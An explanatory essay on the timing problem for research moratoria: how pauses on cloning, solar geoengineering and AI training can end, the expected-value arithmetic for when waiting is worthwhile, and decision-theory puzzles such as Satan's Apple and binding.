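# When to end a research moratorium: the timing problem for proposals to pause technology

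## What a moratorium is and how it can end

A moratorium suspends an activity, and the people who impose it present the suspension as temporary. Governments and scientists have adopted moratoria on commercial whaling, nuclear tests and experiments that join the DNA of different species. Others have proposed them for technologies that would cool the planet and for training large artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Moratoria on research, or on the use of a new technology, often stem from fear of an irreversible disaster. Deciding when to end one is hard because a critic can answer any proposed date by saying that one more year would make resumption safer.

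Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, define a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. They trace the word to Roman law, where an imperial edict could defer payment. They compared twelve historical moratoria, while no previous study had drawn on more than two. Whoever designs a moratorium has to decide at least which activities stop (its scope), who adopts it and whom it binds (its actors), and when or on what grounds it ends (its termination conditions). Afterward, the activity may resume, with or without new controls, or be permanently prohibited.

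### Bans, slowdowns and licences

In principle, a moratorium differs from a ban only in having a time limit. In *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), the President's Council on Bioethics set out the United States' options on cloning. A government can permit an activity, with or without regulation, or prohibit it, either indefinitely (a ban) or for a limited time (a moratorium).

A policy called a moratorium may in practice be a ban. Josh Horton, writing in SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* on proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, points out that the conditions for lifting a moratorium can be so onerous or vague that nobody could ever meet them, which makes it effectively a ban. One of his examples is a proposed international "non-use agreement" on the technology. Its proponents say its duration would stay open to debate, but they don't describe how anyone could lift it.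 Robert Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper commissioned for a US bioethics commission, noticed in the 1990s that people sometimes use "moratorium" to mean just "a ban I don't want to call a ban". A better test than the name is what event would end the suspension, and whether that event could plausibly happen.

A slowdown leaves the work going at a lower speed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies a cap on the computing power that a developer may use to train an AI system. Such a cap would not pause AI development, Finke notes, because better training data and better algorithms would go on producing improvements underneath it. Nor does a cap need a single moment of resumption, since governments can raise it in steps. Finke therefore separates a "relaxation condition", which loosens the limit, from a "termination condition", which ends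 the agreement for good. (A moratorium can also end in steps, if its authors allow for that.)

Under a licensing rule, the activity is lawful for anyone who gets permission. One of the Council's options for cloned embryos was a licensing rule under which an agency would review every research project in advance, register each embryo and set the maximum number of days anyone could grow it. Such a rule stops only the projects that fail review. A moratorium and a licensing rule often come in sequence. Council members who favored a moratorium wanted it partly to allow time to write the licensing rules, and they argued that without a halt few researchers would have much incentive to help.

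### Halting research and halting deployment

The scope of a moratorium affects the timing of its end, because decision-makers considering whether to lift it will have a different amount of information if it halted research than if it halted deployment.

A moratorium on deployment keeps a technology out of use but lets research continue. Most of the proposed moratoriums on sunlight reflection that SRM360 lists take this approach. They would suspend deployment and large experiments but exempt small outdoor ones, so that researchers could keep learning about the risks. A moratorium on research may stop the work that would show when it is safe to resume.

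In its cloning report, the President's Council on Bioethics divided over whether a four-year moratorium would produce useful evidence. Supporters of the moratorium expected that scientists could continue cloning research in animals and would learn whether cloned human embryos offered anything that other sources of stem cells did not. Supporters of regulated research replied that only the research itself could settle the uncertainty. They argued that animal work could not supply the understanding of human disease they wanted, and that scientists needed to compare cells from cloned embryos, cells from ordinary embryos and adult cells side by side in one laboratory. That dispute was mostly about how useful the research would be, but the same disagreement arises when the question is danger. In either case, waiting is informative if researchers can use a permitted substitute, such as an animal,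 a small trial or a weaker version of the system, to answer the question that the moratorium leaves open. Otherwise, the committee that meets in four years will know about as much as the committee that imposed the halt.

A third arrangement pauses only some types of research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying restraint between rival AI powers, describes a pause in which both sides stop advancing their systems' capabilities but continue safety research. Such a pause helps to the extent that the safety research can be done with existing systems.

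Even a moratorium limited to deployment could affect research. Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* warns that the word "moratorium" suggests an undesirable activity, which could deter funders and push some research out of public view. SRM360's article suggests the opposite, that a halt on deployment would reassure a sceptical public and make it easier for researchers to work. Both are conjectures about how people would react.

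### Five ways to end

Herzog and Parson sort termination conditions into a length of time, an outside condition, a rule for deciding, and combinations of these. It helps to separate fixed terms that can be renewed from those that can't, and to add endings that the moratorium's text doesn't provide for, which gives five types, not counting combinations.

- The moratorium lapses on a date. A town closes a footbridge for repainting until 1 May, and on 1 May people walk across it.
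- It lapses unless somebody renews it. The residents of a block of flats vote to forbid barbecues on balconies for one summer; in September the rule dies unless they vote for it again.
- It continues until a condition holds. A physiotherapist tells a runner to stay off the track until she can hop ten times on the injured leg without pain.
- It continues until a named body lifts it. A health inspector shuts a restaurant kitchen, and the kitchen stays shut until the inspector signs, however hard the cook has scrubbed.
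- Somebody breaks it. Four flatmates agree to leave the heating off until November. One of them turns it on during a cold week in October, and by the weekend the agreement is dead.

The footbridge has an end date, a day on the calendar when the moratorium lapses or somebody is due to lift it. The runner has an end condition, a state of affairs that ends the moratorium. Finke compares the two on accuracy (whether meeting the rule means someone has dealt with the risk) and verifiability (whether everyone can tell when the rule is met). A fixed time limit scores high on verifiability and low on accuracy, while a condition about progress in safety scores high on accuracy and medium on verifiability. These are one author's qualitative grades for AI treaties, but the pattern also fits the everyday cases. Everyone can agree on the date, but they can't tell from it what state the runner's leg is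 in.

Each form also gives people ways to pursue their own aims. Finke observes that firms confident a fixed term will not be renewed can spend it preparing to restart at full speed. Interested parties can also lobby over the renewal vote. With an end condition, those who want to resume have reason to satisfy its wording regardless of its intent, and their opponents may put resources into keeping the halt in place after the danger has passed. A named body can weigh evidence that the rule's drafters did not foresee, but its decisions depend heavily on who its members are.

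How people want a moratorium to end tends to depend on why they want it. Those who want to prevent deployment altogether would presumably make it as hard to lift as they can, according to Just Security, while those who want only a protected space for research would ask for a lighter moratorium, such as one with a fixed period.

Every moratorium with a review date also needs a default, which determines whether the moratorium lapses or continues if nobody acts by that date. This is easy to leave out. The four-year proposal in the cloning report called for the moratorium to lapse if Congress took no further action after four years. If the default were for it to continue, opponents of the research could keep it stopped just by preventing a vote. Divided legislatures often fail to act, so the default can matter as much as the date.

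### The quantities in the decision

Suppose scientists have suspended a laboratory method for making a new kind of medicine because they think resuming today would carry a 20% chance of disaster. That 20% is the catastrophe probability, the chance that resuming at a given time causes the disaster the moratorium is meant to prevent. The probability will be lower next year if people use the time to make the method safer, but there is no reason to expect it to change if they do nothing.

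Waiting has a price as well. Suppose the method, once in use, would save 1,000 lives a year. Each further year of suspension then costs 1,000 lives, and this is the cost of delay. (In other cases it might include income forgone, or other dangers that the technology would have reduced.)

Expected value puts the risk of disaster and the deaths caused by delay on one scale. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the disaster would kill 100,000 people, and the method would save 1,000 people a year whether or not the disaster happened. With a 20% chance of disaster, resuming today has an expected toll of 0.20 × 100,000 = 20,000 deaths. This is an average weighted by probability; the actual toll would be zero or 100,000. If a year of safety work would lower the probability to 17%, the expected toll of waiting is 17,000 deaths from the disaster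 plus 1,000 from the delay, or 18,000 in total, so waiting is better by 2,000. If the work would lower it only to 19.5%, the total is 19,500 + 1,000 = 20,500, and resuming at once is better by 500.

The starting risk was 20% in both cases, so the present risk alone cannot settle whether to wait another year. That decision also requires an estimate of how much another year would reduce the risk, and a view on whether deaths from a disaster and deaths from delay should count equally, which was an assumption in the arithmetic.

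The moratorium on the laboratory method has a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that some laboratory breaks the agreement, provided none has already. If that chance is 10% a year, the moratorium has a 90% chance of surviving its first year, an 81% chance of surviving two and about a 59% chance of surviving five. A planned ten-year halt has only about a 35% chance of reaching its planned end. The catastrophe probability applies when research resumes, whereas the chance that a laboratory has broken the agreement grows while the committee deliberates. The laboratory that breaks it early may not be the most careful one.

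The default matters here too, because it can decide the outcome without a majority. Suppose the committee meets after a year, when the probability of catastrophe is 17%, and splits evenly. If the moratorium lapses by default, work resumes at that level of risk. If it continues by default, the method stays unused, and 1,000 more people die each year until a majority votes to end the moratorium.

### The "What next?" problem

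In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, replied that April in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published by Brookings. *Congressional Digest* reprinted part of his reply in *Pros and Cons of Regulating AI* (2024). Most of his objections concern legality, enforcement and competition with other countries, but one, which he calls the "What Next?" problem, concerns the end of the moratorium.

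Villasenor predicted that as the six months ran out, some people would argue for another six months or longer, others for lifting the moratorium completely, and others for a different framework, perhaps with new rules on what was prohibited. Meanwhile, companies would struggle to make decisions about hiring, research investment and products because they could not know which proposal would be adopted.

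Nobody imposed the six-month halt, so the prediction went untested, but the letter's wording helps to explain why it is plausible. "At least six months" sets a minimum and no maximum. The signatories also wrote, in a sentence that Brookings quotes, that developers should build powerful AI only once there was confidence that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable, which is a demanding condition for ending a pause. A signatory who had the six months in mind and one who had this condition in mind could disagree completely in month five about when the pause should end. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the AI pause debate, goes further and describes the letter as a compromise that nobody really supported, whose six months would end with everyone more or less where they had started.

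The cloning report shows the same thing on a smaller scale. When members of the President's Council on Bioethics considered research cloning by itself, seven would have permitted it with regulation, seven would have banned it and only three chose a moratorium. The four-year moratorium appealed well beyond those three because supporters of a permanent ban saw it as a partial step in the right direction. People who support a moratorium for different reasons have little reason to agree on when it should end.

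Villasenor treats the quarrel at expiry as a reason against having a moratorium. The Council members who backed the four-year term thought it was much of the point. They wanted Congress to return to the question and renew the prohibition, make it permanent or abandon it, and they expected the approaching date to force both sides to produce their evidence and arguments. Which view is closer to the truth depends largely on whether the two sides have anything to argue from at expiry. If they agreed only on a number of months, each can repeat in the last month what it believed in the first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a worldwide halt, has a better starting point, which is that leaders should weigh the likelihood and consequences of the risks and benefits against each other for different lengths of a pause.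 For the laboratory method, that would mean comparing halts of one, two and ten years and having a reason to prefer one of them.

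## The argument that every end date is too early

Suppose the committee that suspended the laboratory method proposes to let work resume next January. A critic can object like this:

1. If the moratorium ran for one more year, the catastrophe probability would be lower than it will be in January.
2. A disaster would be far worse than one more year of delay.
3. So the committee should wait a year.
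4. When that year is over, one more year will again lower the probability, and a disaster will still be far worse than a year of delay.
5. So the committee should wait again, and go on waiting every January after that.

The critic asks for only twelve months at a time, but a committee that agreed every time would never lift the moratorium.

This numbered version is a reconstruction. Writers on AI and bioethics tend to publish only part of the argument, often to object to it. Aaronson (2023), in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason*, comes closest to stating it in full. Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working on AI safety at OpenAI that year, asked the signatories of the open letter "Why six months? Why not six weeks or six years?" He also asked how they would ever know it was safe to resume, and why the precautionary principle (roughly, that people should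 put off a possibly disastrous act until they know more) would not apply forever. Alexis Hunt, a reader who favoured eighteen months, worried in the comments that governments would miss a shorter deadline and extend it: "once you extend it once, why not again? and again?"

In bioethics, the reasoning also appears second-hand. In *The moral imperative for bioethics*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) mentions people who think it "simple prudence" to pause and consider the long-term implications of research before it changes the human condition. He calls that an illusion. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists ways in which a pause on AI could go wrong, one of which is that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban". However, Bostrom is predicting what governments might do, while the critic's argument is about what they should do.

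### Three things "premature" can mean

People who call an end date premature may mean that waiting longer would lower the risk, that the evidence does not yet settle whether resuming is safe, or that the benefits of waiting longer would outweigh the drawbacks. Only the third claim is by itself a reason to wait.

Many risky things would become safer if we waited. Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) to a heart operation. A patient may hope for a more skilful surgeon or a safer method, but the disease can kill them while they wait. Surgery may well be safer next year, and safer still the year after, but the patient can't work out from this alone when to have the operation.

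Unsettled evidence isn't enough to justify waiting either. If the moratorium forbids the only work that could settle the question, the committee will lose a year and learn nothing. If a year of animal trials would probably settle it, and the committee would act on the result, waiting may well be worthwhile, depending on what the trials would show and how soon. A committee can also have good reason to wait when there is nothing left to learn, as it might if it knew for certain that the risk would fall from 20% to 17%.

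Aaronson asks when we would know that resuming was safe, or at least that the risks of pausing had come to exceed those of going on. In his account, the strictest advocates of halting AI would resume only when people understand their AI systems deeply enough to explain mathematically why the systems won't do anything bad. He doesn't share this position but finds it consistent, and it supplies an end condition. However, it ignores the benefits lost by waiting. If the remaining risk were one in a million and the mathematics fifty years away, resuming would still fail the standard, though it would be hard to argue that avoiding so small a risk justified forgoing fifty years of benefits. The advocates believe the risk is far higher, so they probably consider this case academic. The second part of Aaronson's question allows for weighing what is lost by waiting against the remaining risk.

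The third step of the critic's argument doesn't follow from the first two. The argument compares the whole disaster with one year of delay, but a year of delay removes only part of the disaster's probability. When a year of safety work at the laboratory lowered the risk only from 20% to 19.5%, waiting did more harm than good in expectation, even though the disaster was a hundred times worse than the delay. In that case both of the critic's premises are true and the conclusion is false.

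### How many years can be worth waiting

The exchange rate is the smallest fall in catastrophe probability that makes one more year of delay worthwhile. Call it c. To get a definite number, make the disaster twice as large as before, so that it would kill 200,000 people, and keep the cost of delay at 1,000 lives a year. If all these deaths count equally, a year is worth waiting when the fall in probability multiplied by 200,000 comes to at least 1,000. That makes c half a percentage point. (People who value the deaths differently will get a different c.)

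This limits how often the critic can be right. Suppose the risk starts at p and never rises. Each year that is worth waiting lowers the risk by at least c, so n such years lower it by at least n × c. The risk can't fall below zero, so the total reduction is at most p, and n is at most p/c. If p is 20% and c is half a percentage point, at most 40 years can be worth waiting, however the safety work goes.

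The true number will usually be smaller, because the easiest improvements tend to come early. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. For some of those years, here are the deaths that waiting through the year would prevent on average and the deaths it would cause.

| Year of waiting | Risk at its start | Fall during the year (percentage points) | Expected deaths avoided | Deaths from delay |
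|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 2.00 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 13.1% | 1.31 | 2,624 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 7.7% | 0.77 | 1,550 | 1,000 |
| 14 | 5.1% | 0.51 | 1,017 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 4.6% | 0.46 | 915 | 1,000 |

Waiting is worthwhile for fourteen years but not for a fifteenth. The critic is right that a fifteenth year would make resumption safer, but the extra delay would lead to 1,000 deaths while saving 915 lives.

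The totals lead to the same conclusion. The expected toll is 40,000 deaths if research resumes today and about 23,150 if it resumes after fourteen years, with 14,000 of those caused by the delay. After forty years the risk would be down to 0.3%, but the expected toll would be about 40,600, slightly worse than resuming today. In general, if each year of delay does the same harm, a halt longer than p/c years can't beat resuming at once, because the harm from the delay alone exceeds the expected toll of the disaster.

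A higher starting risk raises the maximum number of worthwhile years, but only up to a limit, because no probability exceeds 100%. Even if disaster were certain today, at most 200 years would be worthwhile if c were half a percentage point.

A ban can still be the right choice. Suppose the laboratory method will be obsolete in thirty years and nothing can lower the risk below 20%. Never resuming would then lead to 30,000 deaths, while resuming today would lead to 40,000 on average, so the committee should give the method up. The forty-year ceiling doesn't rule this out, because the method will be obsolete before then. But this argument assumes that the risk won't fall, whereas the critic keeps promising that it will fall by next January. Someone who wants a ban on these grounds should say so and defend the claim that more time won't reduce the risk.

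### What could rescue the argument

If c is negligible, the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters. People usually arrive at a negligible c by counting everyone who might live in the future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises an earlier argument of Bostrom's to this effect. A humanity that spread through space could eventually support far more than 10^23 lives, so "even a minuscule reduction" in the probability of extinction is worth more than the few billion lives that faster technology might save. The essay rejects this argument, but anyone who accepts it will take c to be very small.

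Even a very small c doesn't produce an endless moratorium if the gains from waiting shrink each year. Suppose the disaster at the laboratory would kill 200 million people, a thousand times as many as before. Then c is a thousand times smaller, and the ceiling rises from 40 years to 40,000. But if safety work still removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the number of years worth waiting rises only from 14 to 79. After that, the yearly gain is too small to justify further delay. If the gains shrink in this way, the critic can justify an endless moratorium only if c is exactly zero, which means that a year's delay does no harm at all. Still, most people who would have benefited from the method will have died by the end of a 79-year moratorium.

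The gains from waiting might not shrink. If the risk fell by exactly half a percentage point every year, it would be worth waiting all forty years, but the risk would then be zero and further waiting would not reduce it. Steady gains can therefore justify waiting up to the forty-year ceiling, but no longer. Because a probability can't fall below zero, a longer wait would have to bring some other benefit that has no upper limit, such as a product that gets better every year forever.

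The derivation also assumed that the risk never rises, but it might during a long moratorium. Bostrom mentions a pause on AI development during which computer hardware and algorithms keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends and is more dangerous than if it had advanced steadily. If waiting raises the risk, the critic's opening premise is false and the committee should hurry to end the moratorium. The critic's argument is stronger if the risk sometimes jumps and safety work then brings it back down. Suppose the laboratory risk has fallen to 7% after ten years, and then somebody publishes a cheap version of the method that any careless amateur could use. The risk returns to 20%, and it is worth waiting another fourteen years. If something like this happened every decade, each wait would be justified at the time and the moratorium could go on indefinitely.

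This argument works only if the committee is surprised every time. A committee that expected the cheap version would have resumed research at 7%, before that version arrived. A foreseeable rise in risk is therefore a reason to end the moratorium sooner.

### Progress that comes in jumps

The table suggests a simple rule of estimating each January how far the risk would fall in the coming year, and resuming research if the fall would be less than c. The rule works when the risk falls by less each year than it did the year before, but it can end a moratorium far too early when progress is uneven.

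*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) derives a rule of this sort for superintelligent AI. Humanity faces some chance of extinction each year from other causes, such as nuclear or biological weapons, and the AI would protect against these if it worked. Launching it is also risky, but people can reduce that risk by waiting. Binder finds that delay improves humanity's chance of survival as long as the chance of a safe launch is growing, relative to its current level, at a yearly rate higher than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Once growth falls below that rate, delay lowers humanity's chance of survival. A footnote adds that this is only true locally, because growth may speed up again later, which could make a long enough wait worthwhile.

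The laboratory example shows how large the error can be. Suppose researchers need five years to build a sealed test chamber. The risk falls by only 0.2 points a year for the first four years, then by 8 points in the fifth, when the chamber is running. At the first January meeting, the committee compares a gain of 0.2 points with a c of 0.5 and resumes work at a risk of 20%. Waiting the full five years would have reduced the risk by 8.8 points, while the delay would have done harm equivalent to 2.5 points. Resuming at the first meeting therefore loses 12,600 lives on average.

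A better rule is to resume when no wait of *any* length would be worthwhile, meaning that the total fall in risk over any number of years would be less than c times that number. The ceiling limits how far ahead the committee has to look. At a risk of 20%, no wait longer than forty years can be worthwhile, and at 4%, none longer than eight.

Bostrom expects a jump of this kind in AI. He argues that once a full-strength system exists, researchers can study it instead of its weaker predecessors, and he calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". If he is right, a moratorium that forbids building such a system also postpones the windfall. Waiting for the jump would then be a poor reason to extend that moratorium, but it could be a good reason to pause after the system is built and before anyone deploys it.

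If risk can fall in jumps, a critic who has lost the argument about next year's fraction of a point can still argue that a breakthrough is five years away. This is a better claim than the original one because it can turn out to be wrong. The committee can ask what the breakthrough is, how much risk it would remove and whether anybody has started building the chamber. If the chamber is still five years away after three years, the committee has a reason to distrust the forecast, but 3,000 lives have also been lost. The ceiling doesn't limit this kind of loss, because it counts only years in which waiting reduces risk enough to justify the deaths, and these years were only expected to do so.

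### The argument that every date is too late

People who want to end a moratorium have an equally short argument. They say that people die because of each day it lasts, so whatever date the committee picks, an earlier one would have saved some of them. They conclude that any date is too late and that the committee should never have stopped the work.

Pinker comes close to this argument in an article he wrote after a new gene-editing method had led to calls for moratoria. He writes that the main moral goal for bioethics is to "Get out of the way." He cites an estimate that the world lost 2.5 billion years of healthy life to disease and disability in 2010, and says that even a one-year delay to an effective treatment could mean death, suffering or disability for millions.

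Pinker accepts that individuals need protection from identifiable harm, but he thinks existing safeguards are ample. He also thinks forecasts more than a few years ahead are so unreliable that policies based on them will almost certainly do more harm than good, and that people can deal with foreseeable harms as they arise. Waiting for harms to appear is reasonable for a drug with a bad side effect, which doctors can stop prescribing, but much less reasonable for the irreversible disasters that many moratoria are meant to prevent.

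Pinker's confidence about the harm from delay also conflicts somewhat with his doubts about forecasting. The Conversation's *Bioethics is a moral imperative*, a reply to his article, calls the point about delay "more compelling" than the one before it, but points out that one paragraph later Pinker doubts whether anyone can make accurate predictions. The millions of deaths are also a prediction, because they depend on the delayed treatment being effective, and Pinker himself lists celebrated cancer cures that disappointed.

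The philosopher Julian Savulescu, writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, agrees with Pinker that delaying research has "life and death consequences". But he disputes the claim that safeguards are ample, and cites a death in a gene therapy trial as evidence that ethics review needs to improve. In his version, bioethics should get out of the way *when* it should get out of the way. This is a weaker slogan than Pinker's but a more accurate one, because it leaves open when that is.

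For AI, Bostrom gives the largest number. He writes that without superintelligence, 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year. But a year's delay loses only the lives that the technology would have saved in that year, which is none if the launch goes wrong. Bostrom also insists on taking "both sides of the ledger" into account, and under many of his assumptions the best plan includes a pause of months or a few years before launch.

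Critics who find every end date too early consider only the risk that another year of waiting would remove, while those who find every date too late consider only the lives that would be lost. At the laboratory, both are right that another year would make the work safer and would also lead to 1,000 deaths, and this is as true in the fifteenth year as in the fifth. Yet the committee should wait in the fifth year, when waiting avoids 2,624 expected deaths, and end the moratorium in the fifteenth, when it avoids only 915. Neither critic mentions how many deaths another year would avoid, so their premises can't settle what the committee should do, even though they are true.

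## Cases in which no end date is best

The limits in the previous section apply only if a year of delay does some harm. If it does none, any year that makes resumption even slightly safer is worth waiting for, and a critic who asks for one more year is always right. But a committee that agrees every time never resumes, so it gains nothing by waiting. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly through short, unusual thought experiments.

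John Pollock published the shortest of these cases in the journal *Noûs* in 1983, and Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* reprints it. Fine wine usually improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever. No night is the best one to drink it, because the wine will always be better the next night. But an immortal owner who always waits will never drink it, and would have done better to open it on the first night, when it was at its worst.

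Landesman's *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (1995) applies the problem to charity. Landesman argues that whatever date the founder picks for paying out a trust, a later date could have helped more people, because the money earns compound interest and there will always be people who need help. Dorf on Law's *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) gives the example of a foundation with $100 million that can relieve one patient of an incurable disease for a year for $100, a price that never rises faster than inflation. If the foundation spends everything now, it can treat a million patients for a year. If its investments earn, say, 5% a year above inflation, it could treat nearly 2 million after fourteen years and about 131 million after a century, but it would treat nobody if it waited forever.

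In other versions, waiting is unpleasant as well. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) discusses a puzzle called "Trumped", in which Donald arrives in Purgatory and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so he accepts. The next evening, before he has had his two days, God offers him two more in return for another day in Hell. After ten deals, Donald has spent ten days in Hell and is owed twenty in Heaven. He accepts every deal for the same good reason, and so spends eternity in Hell.

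### The puzzle with an upper limit

The problem remains even if we require a rational person's utilities (numbers measuring how good outcomes are for that person) to have an upper limit, so the trust's unlimited growth is not the cause. Arntzenius and colleagues note that this requirement is the standard remedy for some other puzzles about infinity.

Suppose that resuming research in year n is worth n/(n + 1), which could be the chance that resumption goes safely, and that never resuming is worth 0. The value is 1/2 in year 1, 2/3 in year 2 and 99/100 in year 99. Waiting from year n to year n + 1 adds 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which soon becomes tiny but is never zero. So resuming a year later is always better, and no year is best, even though the value always stays below 1.

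The problem arises because the value of a halt approaches 1 as the halt gets longer, but a halt that never ends is worth 0. Bartha, Barker and Hájek, in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014), call this "discontinuity at infinity". Each choice in an endless series looks reasonable, but the choice they converge on is much worse than the trend would suggest. The puzzle arises only for people who think a perfectly safe resumption would be better than a permanent ban, since anyone else should never resume.

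Mathematicians who study optimal stopping (choosing when to stop waiting and act) call the habit that causes the damage a "one-stage look-ahead rule". *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, describes it as stopping as soon as that is at least as good as waiting one more stage and stopping then. Whenever people following the rule would wait, waiting is optimal, provided that an optimal rule exists. One does exist when there is a fixed last date, so a committee that had to resume by year 50 would be right to follow the rule and wait until then. The guarantee doesn't apply if there is no last date and no best year. The chapter mentions problems in which people who follow the rule wait forever and receive nothing, which makes it the worst of all stopping rules. Looking only one year ahead, which could make a committee resume too early in the previous section, keeps it from ever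 resuming in these cases.

### Why step-by-step reasoning fails

Arntzenius and colleagues examine the reasoning more closely in a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take whichever she likes. The only penalty is that she must leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many. She likes apple, but she cares more about staying. Satan advises her to think about one piece at a time. If she is going to take finitely many other pieces, taking the first gives her more apple and no penalty. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will have to leave anyway and might as well have the extra apple. So she should take the first piece whatever else she does, and the same goes for every other piece.

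Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns numbers to the result. The first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2, the next is worth 1/4, and so on, while expulsion is worth −10. Eve ends up with 1 − 10 = −9 if she takes every piece and 0 if she takes none.

Satan's argument relies on dominance. An option is dominant if it gives a better result than the alternative whatever else happens, and choosing it is normally rational. To show why, Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a partygoer whose green trousers go better than any other pair with every possible choice of shoes, socks and so on. There are finitely many outfits, so at least one is best, and it must include the green trousers, because swapping them into any other outfit would improve it. So a rational person wears them. This argument assumes that some outfit is best, which might be false if there were infinitely many.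 Eve has no best option, since any finite collection of pieces could be improved by adding one more. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in infinite cases rationality doesn't require people to choose their dominant options.

This is a good answer for anyone who has to set the length of a moratorium and can't change it later. Whatever year the halt is set to end, ending it one year later would be better, but it doesn't follow that the committee should choose a permanent halt.

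If Eve decides about the pieces in sequence, however, Arntzenius and colleagues argue for a conclusion that is much harder to accept. If she is certain that her choice about each piece won't affect her later choices, she is rationally required to take every piece, even though she must then leave the Garden. They try to make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he serves her best by taking piece 37. The other advisers reason the same way, so they take every piece and Eve is expelled.

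Eve gains from one more piece of apple whatever she does later, but a committee that votes every year on a moratorium gains from one more year of waiting only if it, or a later committee, eventually resumes the research. If nobody ever will, resuming in year 10 is worth 10/11 and waiting is worth nothing. Waiting is therefore not dominant, and a committee that treats it as dominant is making the same mistake as Donald, who weighs each deal as though it were the last and ignores the deals he will go on to accept.

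Thinking ahead still doesn't give the committee a date. Suppose each year's committee trusts the next one to choose well. The next committee could get a higher value just by resuming at once, so this year's committee waits. But every committee reasons this way, so none ever resumes, and their trust was misplaced. Now suppose one committee sees this coming and resumes. Its predecessors were right to wait, but it should have asked why its own successor wouldn't do the same a year later, at a higher value. The committees can't all predict one another correctly and all make the best choice.

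### Picking a date that is good enough

When no year is best, a committee could still pick a good one. The philosopher Michael Slote defended this policy, known as satisficing, and thought it could be rational to settle for a good enough option even when a better one is available. The case for satisficing is easier to make here, because every option has a better alternative. Meacham adds a similar rule to standard decision theory. If no option is best, a person may choose any option whose value is within a tiny margin of the upper limit or, if there is no upper limit, above some very high figure.

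With a margin of 0.01, the committee may resume in year 99 or later. With a margin of 0.001, it must wait until at least year 999. Nothing in the puzzle determines which margin to use, though the choice makes a difference of 900 years. If the value has no upper limit, as with the trust, "close to the best" has no meaning. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a person whom God allows to live for any finite time they like. They can advise the person to name a very large number if the value of a longer life levels off. Otherwise, they can only rank the answers, with two years better than one and three better than two. People do still choose end dates in practice. Landesman and some colleagues reportedly set up a real charitable trust to last about a century.

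Satisficing, or choosing any date that is good enough, works better for a committee that sets the date once than for one that votes every year. In year 99, a committee that votes every year can resume research or plan to resume in year 100, since both are good enough. It has the same choice in year 100 and every later year. Because the rule never requires the committee to end the moratorium, it could keep postponing by a year and wait forever without breaking the rule.

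### Binding the committee in advance

The committee could avoid the yearly vote by binding itself, that is, by fixing its future choices so that it can't revise them. Eve could bind herself at the start to take the first million pieces and no more. A resolution wouldn't be enough, as Arntzenius and colleagues point out, because after the millionth piece she would still have good reason to take another. Binding turns the series of choices into a single choice, in which dominance no longer requires her to take every piece. She must still pick a number, and although a million is no more rational than two million, any finite number keeps her in the Garden.

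Eve's binding has to be extremely strong. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with observing that even a tiny chance of a lapse at each offer would ruin her plan. Suppose she means to refuse every later piece but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each. Over infinitely many offers, she is practically certain to take infinitely many pieces.

For a moratorium, lapses have the opposite effect, because a single one ends it. Suppose a committee always intends to renew the halt, but the halt lapses unless the committee votes, and each year there is a 1% chance that too few members turn up. Then the halt will almost certainly end at some point. If ending it in year n is worth n/(n + 1), the expected value is about 0.96, roughly what the committee would get by binding itself to resume in year 26. So if nobody could prevent or reverse a lapse, a small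 yearly chance of one would do nearly as much good as an unbreakable law to resume.

Arntzenius and colleagues say that people like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind", and they see no reason to give up standard decision theory. Meacham calls the idea behind this the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has an unwelcome result only for people who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory.

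Meacham rejects the principle. People who can bind themselves have extra options, so they face a different decision. Even if Eve would be fine in that situation, the advice she gets in this one is no better. Meacham accepts that the excuse would work if no theory could keep her out of trouble without binding, but some theories can. One is Meacham's own "cohesive decision theory", under which people should do whatever they would have bound themselves to do if they had been able to, judged by their initial beliefs and values. Eve could follow it without any special power over her future self. It allows her to stop at some point but doesn't oblige her to. Meacham notes that theories by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen would oblige her to stop if she had planned to.

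The objection is even more persuasive when applied to a committee. Legislatures can usually repeal what earlier ones enacted, so it helps little to tell one that its problem would disappear if repeal were impossible. But the alternative theories have a drawback too. They require a committee that planned to resume in year 99 to do so, even though waiting another year would sacrifice nothing and make resumption safer. In the pure puzzle, that is hard to justify in year 99, except by pointing out what would happen if every committee took the extra year.

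### Accepting that every choice is open to criticism

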